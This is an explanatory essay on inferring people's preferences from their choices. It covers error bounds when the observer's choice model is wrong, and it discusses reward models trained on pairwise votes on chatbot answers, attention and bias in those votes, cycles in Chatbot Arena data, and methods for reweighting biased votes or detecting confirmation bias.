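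Taken literally, the condition also fails whenever the person's choice doesn't depend on the unknown reward, because the log probability is then flat. The proof needs the curvature only on average over the data, which is easier to satisfy. But if only one choice in a hundred depends on the reward, the average curvature is about a hundredth of that choice's curvature, and the bound on the squared error is a hundred times looser. Steinhardt and Evans's observer is in this position and can be right on 99 days without learning anything about why the person was working.

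Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself when the observer is wrong about the discount factor. With A possible actions and no reward larger than R_max, it is at most

2 × A × R_max × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

The bound shrinks to 0 as the two discount factors, γ and γ′, approach each other, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, whereas assuming that all five actions are equally likely gives a divergence of at most 1.6.

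### Grids and moon landings

The simulations are therefore a better guide than the bound to how much damage to expect. Hong and colleagues used three maps, each 8 by 4 squares, on which a person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

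Some simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping. Suppose a route reaches the goal 30% of the time, but someone believes it succeeds 90% of the time. She will choose it over a guaranteed waypoint worth 1 if the goal is worth more than 1.1 to her. An observer who assumes she knows the true risk will conclude from that choice that the goal is worth more than 3.3. Other simulated people discounted the future too steeply and stopped at the waypoint too often. For both biases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew more slowly than the divergence.

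The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position from 32 possibilities, using 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or hadn't finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network to stand in for the person, and gave the observer a model that mixed it with a near-optimal player. As the human-like network's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. There was no sign that an almost correct model could lead to a very large error.

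This is good evidence that a better model helps when the observer knows everything about the reward except one number. It is weaker evidence about modelling in practice, because the researchers improved the observer's model by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to explain. Someone who improves a model by adding a bias from a psychology textbook may fix one error and leave another that matters more.

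### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define "small error" and "bad outcome" differently.

| Result | What counts as a small error | What counts as a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No tolerance for a wrong γ | Any difference in γ | A very different order of policies, for at least one possible reward |
| No tolerance for slightly wrong choice rates | A small change in behaviour under every reward | The opposite order of policies, for at least one possible reward |
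| Damage from adversarial errors | Low divergence in every situation, under every reward | A large error in the reward, for one chosen set of data |
| Damage in proportion to the error | Low average divergence in the situations the person gets into | A large squared error in the reward, averaged over random sets of data |

The results seem to conflict most directly over the discount factor. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples need large rewards that almost cancel, and the closer the two discount factors are, the larger those rewards must be. The penalty for leaving must be more than 100 to reverse the woman's preference for the park when γ is off by 0.01, and more than 1,000 when γ is off by 0.001. An observer who knew that no single step was worth more than 50 to her could rule out a reversal for any error below 0.02. Hong and colleagues' bound contains the largest possible reward for a similar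 reason. Their experiments had only one unknown number, so no pair of cancelling rewards could arise.

The same mistake can also be large by one measure of a bad outcome and small by another. If the observer thinks coffee is better by 0.01 when tea is better by 0.01, the squared error is tiny, but Skalse and Abate's distance is at its maximum. If it thinks tea is better by 10 when tea is better by 1, the squared error is large and the distance is 0. Neither mistake matters much for a colleague fetching one drink, since the first leads to a drink that is worse by 0.01 and the second still leads to the better drink. But the second matters a great deal to someone deciding how much of her money to spend on tea.

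For most practical purposes, I think the average-case results better predict how an observer will do with ordinary rewards, provided it has seen choices that depend on the preferences it is trying to infer. The worst-case results show what it has to rule out first. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer that assumed softmax choice sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour altogether. Ordinary biases can therefore be harmful too, though the biases in those simulations were not small errors.

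An observer can test for the discount problem by repeating the inference with slightly different values of γ and checking whether the recommended plan changes. It can also limit the size of the rewards it considers, but Skalse and Abate warn that this helps only if the true reward is within the limit. If the woman did love entering the park and dread leaving it, an observer that had ruled out large rewards could not learn this.

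## People comparing chatbot answers

Much of what chatbots learn about human preferences comes from people who read two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Developers use these votes to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They often build it by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

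The Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax for two options, converts the scores into vote probabilities, here with β set to 1. If answer 1 scores higher by 1, the model predicts that it will win 73% of the time. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for answer 1 and 1.31 for a vote for answer 2. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty, which makes people's votes as probable as possible under the model. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

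If voters split 60–40 between two answers, the best-fitting difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they split 50–50, the difference is 0, and the reward model scores the two answers as equally good.

When votes split evenly between two answers, the answers may well be equally good, or the voters may have missed something. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer correctly warns against it, and the other says in clear, confident prose that there is no problem. If one voter in ten knows the facts and the rest are equally likely to pick either answer, the correct one gets 55% of the votes. Its score will be only 0.2 higher, as we would expect if the other answer were just slightly worse written. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people may also reward confidence when the answer is wrong, so the dangerous answer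 could win.

### Attention as a cost

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models such votes with the formula

log odds = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in value that voters would find if they took everything relevant into account. The attention parameter β sets how strongly that difference affects their votes. The default η is a bias towards one answer caused by its position, its format or what voters expected beforehand. The formula is the same as the one for the tea drinker with a habit, except that β and η can differ between pairs of answers.

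The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people check their options only as far as the effort is worthwhile. Suppose one of two answers is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and picking it is worth Δ more than picking the other. The voter decides how accurate to be. Guessing gives her an accuracy p of 50% for free, and anything better requires information, which costs her κ per unit. Her expected gain is

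Δ × p − κ × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The part in square brackets is the information she needs, measured as the fall in her uncertainty. It is 0 when she guesses and ln 2 when she is always right. She should keep checking until a little more accuracy is worth exactly what it costs:

Δ = κ × ln(p/(1 − p)).

Her log odds of choosing the better answer are therefore Δ/κ, so β is 1/κ. If Δ is 1 and information is easy to get (κ = 0.5), she picks the better answer 88% of the time. For the same Δ, if information is hard to get (κ = 5), she picks the better answer 55% of the time.

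The default appears when one answer looks better before she checks. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solve the general problem. If v(a) is the true value of option a, the solution has the form

P(a | values) ∝ P(a) × exp(v(a)/κ),

where P(a) is how often she picks option a overall, averaged over everything its value might turn out to be. With two options, the log odds are ln(P(1)/P(2)) + Δ/κ, and the first term is η. Ortega and Braun's formula looks the same, but there the default is given in advance, whereas here it follows from what the person expects and how much checking costs. If the options look alike beforehand, P(1) and P(2) are equal and the formula reduces to plain softmax.

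Suppose a voter has learned that when two answers disagree, the better-formatted one is right four times out of five. With Δ = 1 and κ = 0.5, her best strategy is to pick the better-formatted answer 89% of the time overall, which makes η about 2.1. She picks it 98% of the time when it is right, but when it is wrong she still picks it 53% of the time, so the votes split almost evenly. If κ rises above about 0.72, checking is no longer worth the effort, and she picks the better-formatted answer every time.

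Matějka and McKay's model also avoids Debreu's objection to softmax. A person who knows that two options are duplicates gains nothing from telling them apart, so adding the second doesn't change how often she picks that kind of option.

For votes on chatbot answers, the derivation is exact only when someone votes on a particular pair whose merits are fixed but unknown to her, and she does at least some checking. Xing uses the formula more broadly, letting η include effects of order and format that are unrelated to sensible expectations. Xing therefore presents the formula as an assumption that the theory motivates but does not prove.

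### Three unknowns in one number

However many people vote on a pair, they reveal only one number about it, the log odds. The 55–45 split over the two medicines gives log odds of 0.2, which fits all of these explanations:

| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner is slightly better and voters read carefully | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner is much better but few voters notice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
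| The winner is much worse but looks better | −2 | 1 | 2.2 |

An observer can choose any values for the answers and any β for each pair, and still fit the votes perfectly by setting η to the log odds minus βΔ. Xing points out that a larger reward model or more votes of the same kind cannot show which of these explanations is right, because the votes are equally probable under all of them.

If developers could rule out defaults, the majority's choice would show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Showing each pair in both orders lets them remove a bias towards the first answer, just as swapping the buttons did for the tea drinker. Changing the order doesn't remove the effect of good formatting, because the formatting moves with the answer.

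When attention is low, the observer needs many more votes, even if there is no default and the observer knows β. Suppose one answer is better by 1 and the observer wants to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 votes if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1, a tenth of the attention.

If voters split evenly on a pair of answers because they can't see the difference, extra votes on that pair will be the least informative ones available. This complicates the choice of which pairs to ask about. Under Bradley–Terry, a vote reveals most about the difference in score when the outcome is close to 50–50, so evenly split pairs seem like the best ones to collect more votes on.

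Developers could instead collect data other than votes, such as how long each voter took. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) add two questions about each answer, asking whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. They assume that an answer's value follows a normal distribution across judgements, and prove that the two questions determine its average and spread. For example, with the bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

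This separates disagreement from a small difference in value, but it doesn't reveal an error that nobody noticed, because an answer with an unnoticed error can still clear either bar. Fang and colleagues also took their extra labels from other reward models and language models, so their experiments don't show how well people would answer such questions. People's bars may also move. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous AI models and can vote that "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that they did so in 17.0% of votes. It attributes a rise in such votes to the voters, except for whatever part can be explained by changes in the prompts, models and website.

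### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

When β varies between pairs, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even if most voters pick the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The number ε sets the overall strength of the votes.

| Pair | Δ | β | Log odds | Share voting for the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
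| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

This might happen if B and C make the same argument but C gets one step wrong. The mistake is easy to spot when the two are side by side. A takes a different approach, so it is harder to compare with either of them.

If a single score for each answer could explain these votes, the log odds would add up. A's lead over B (ε) plus B's lead over C (5ε) would equal A's lead over C, which would then be 6ε. It is only ε, so no set of scores fits, and training settles on the nearest one. When ε is small and every pair gets the same number of votes, the nearest set is approximately the one with the smallest squared errors. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two scores a and b. The quantity to minimise is

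(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

At the minimum, its slope is zero with respect to both scores, which gives

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε.

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and most voters prefer it to either of the others.

When every pair gets equally many votes, the ranking follows the total number of wins, as with Procaccia and colleagues' descriptions of Paris. Voting theorists call this total a Borda count. With ε = 0.4 and 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 votes against B and 60 against C, or 120 in total. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, or 128 in total, so B ranks above A.

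*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that ranking options by their total wins in pairwise votes can overrule a majority, even when everyone votes carefully. Three people in a group of five like blue best, then red, then green, and the other two like red best, then green, then blue. If each person votes on every pair, red gets seven wins and blue gets six, so red comes first although most of the group prefers blue to red.

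Xing's reversal also depends on which pairs people see. For small ε, A gets the highest score if the A–B pair gets more than twice as many votes as each of the other pairs. A developer could therefore change the winner, with the same answers and voters, just by changing how often each pair comes up.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

An observer can test whether one score per answer explains the votes by adding the log odds of each step around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. If it does, the total is zero. In the example above, the total is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

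Passing this test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. If every voter has the same β, and formatting adds a fixed bonus to each answer, the log odds still add up perfectly, and the reward model fits the votes exactly with the formatting bonus included in every score.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the options are AI models instead of single answers. From 57,477 votes, Xing removed ties, then removed pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, and kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

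Xing then split the log odds into the part that the best-fitting scores reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds, with more weight on pairs with more votes. Chance alone would produce some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which Bradley–Terry was exactly true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

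This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model cannot fully explain the votes, though the scores account for nearly all of the variation. The result held when Xing required at least 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

It is much weaker evidence about attention. Xing notes that the excess was largest for coding prompts, which may be the hardest to judge, but those votes were too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.088). Mathematics prompts showed no excess, although checking their answers can also be hard.

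Pooling different voters can produce cycles even if every voter is fully attentive. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses the classic example, from the 18th century. One voter ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log odds are ln 2 at each step, so they add up to about 2.1 around the loop. Pooling different prompts can also produce cycles, for instance if one model is best at coding and another at poetry. Xing acknowledges that the Arena data can't rule out these explanations.

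*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between similar models were more lopsided than the models' scores predicted. Under the simplest version of the attention account, they should have been closer to even than predicted, because voters struggle to tell similar models apart. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of the same model and 1.26 times as large between different sizes. One possible reason is that similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

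These figures leave out ties, which were also more common between related models (about 44% of votes, versus 35% for unrelated ones). Voters who noticed no difference may have called a tie, leaving only the votes of those who did notice one. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because when ties counted as half a win for each side, the two multipliers fell to 1.19 and 1.10 but stayed above 1.

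Xing's formula can fit either pattern, since β can take any value for any pair. Bakshi and colleagues could estimate how β varies only because they had grouped the models by developer, generation and version before looking at the votes. They also can't separate the effect of similarity from differences between voters. Correcting for similarity hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters mainly to a developer who wants to know how clearly a new version beats the old one. An Arena score covers a model's answers to all kinds of prompts, so their result may not apply to reward models, which score an answer to a particular prompt.

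### Giving suspect votes less weight

If the votes can't show which of them to trust, the observer has to find out some other way. Horter and colleagues rely on a language model's guess about which votes are biased. If it puts the probability that a vote is biased at D, that vote gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a vote with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002. The method therefore comes close to deleting the votes that look biased.

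The researchers tested the method on questions that cover 29 biases, each with a correct answer and an answer typical of the bias. They simulated people's votes between the two answers, usually with the biased answer winning three times out of four. They then trained a chatbot on the resulting rewards and counted its correct answers.

| Share of votes for the biased answer | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with a separate β for each vote |
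|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the chatbot got 42.4% right. Training on the biased votes in the usual way therefore made it much worse, while training on them with a varying β made it better. Other fixed values of β, such as 0.1 or 0.5, didn't help, because they change the size of the inferred preference but not its direction.

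The method works only if the language model takes into account which answer the voter chose. In a smaller test with 205 questions, Horter and colleagues tried a version that considered only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. The chatbot then got 9.4% right, about the same as with β = 1, compared with 54.6% when the language model assessed the chosen answer. Lowering β equally for every vote on a question still leaves the biased answer with three quarters of the votes. Fitting one β to each type of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues did, has the same limitation.

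So the method depends on the language model being able to recognise the bias. For the 21 biases the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share was at most one point higher. The method also relied on 20 examples of each bias, labelled by people who knew the right answers. The researchers used these to find the biases for which the model tended to pick the wrong answer as biased, and reversed its judgements for those.

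The method must also assume that the preference it discards isn't what the voter really wants. This is reasonable for a question about probability, which has a correct answer. But if voters like blunt answers and the language model classifies bluntness as a bias, the method will replace a real preference with the language model's own. Horter and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that they override people only where long-running psychological research has found human choices to be less rational.

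### Changing what the user sees

The other response is to change what happens to a person and watch how she reacts, as Biechy and colleagues do to detect confirmation bias. Someone convinced that one chatbot gives better advice than another might overlook its mistakes and never switch. In the researchers' simulations, users with this bias lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. An observer may be unable to identify such users just by watching them, but can expose the bias by making their favourite option fail repeatedly.

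In one simulation, the user starts as if she had seen her favourite option succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to work 83% of the time. She expects the two alternatives to work 33% and 38% of the time. The observer then makes the favourite fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user counts 5 successes and 17 failures, lowers her estimate to 23%, and will probably try something else. A user who sees every failure as a success counts 21 successes and 1 failure, and raises her estimate to 95%.

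After those 16 rounds, in which the user had to stick with her favourite, the observer could tell the two kinds of user apart with 95% accuracy. When she could choose freely and the observer interfered only if she picked the favourite, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had about 10 failures instead of 16.

These results come from an extreme bias. With the settings Biechy and colleagues used, the biased user at first notices fewer than one failure in 3,000. When they weakened the bias until she initially noticed about one in nine, the observer needed 24 rounds to reach 95% accuracy if it could dictate her choices. If she chose freely, it didn't reach that accuracy within 600 rounds. Real people who overlook some failures, but not nearly all, would presumably be harder to identify.

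Qwen3-4B, a small language model, made poor use of the evidence when put in the observer's place. It did no better than chance when it saw only a user's choices, and classified up to 68% of users correctly when it also saw which failures the observer had caused. Its confidence scores were more useful than its classifications, because at best they ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time.

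The test rests on strong assumptions about the user. She must want successes, update her beliefs by Bayes' rule on the outcomes she perceives, and pick each option in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be the best. The observer must also know roughly how confident she was at the start.

Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest testing only people who have consented, where little is at stake, and using counter-evidence that those people can check. Real evidence is also preferable because, when the observer causes the failures, an unbiased user who abandons her favourite has learned something false, and a user who stays with it may be right about how well it normally works.
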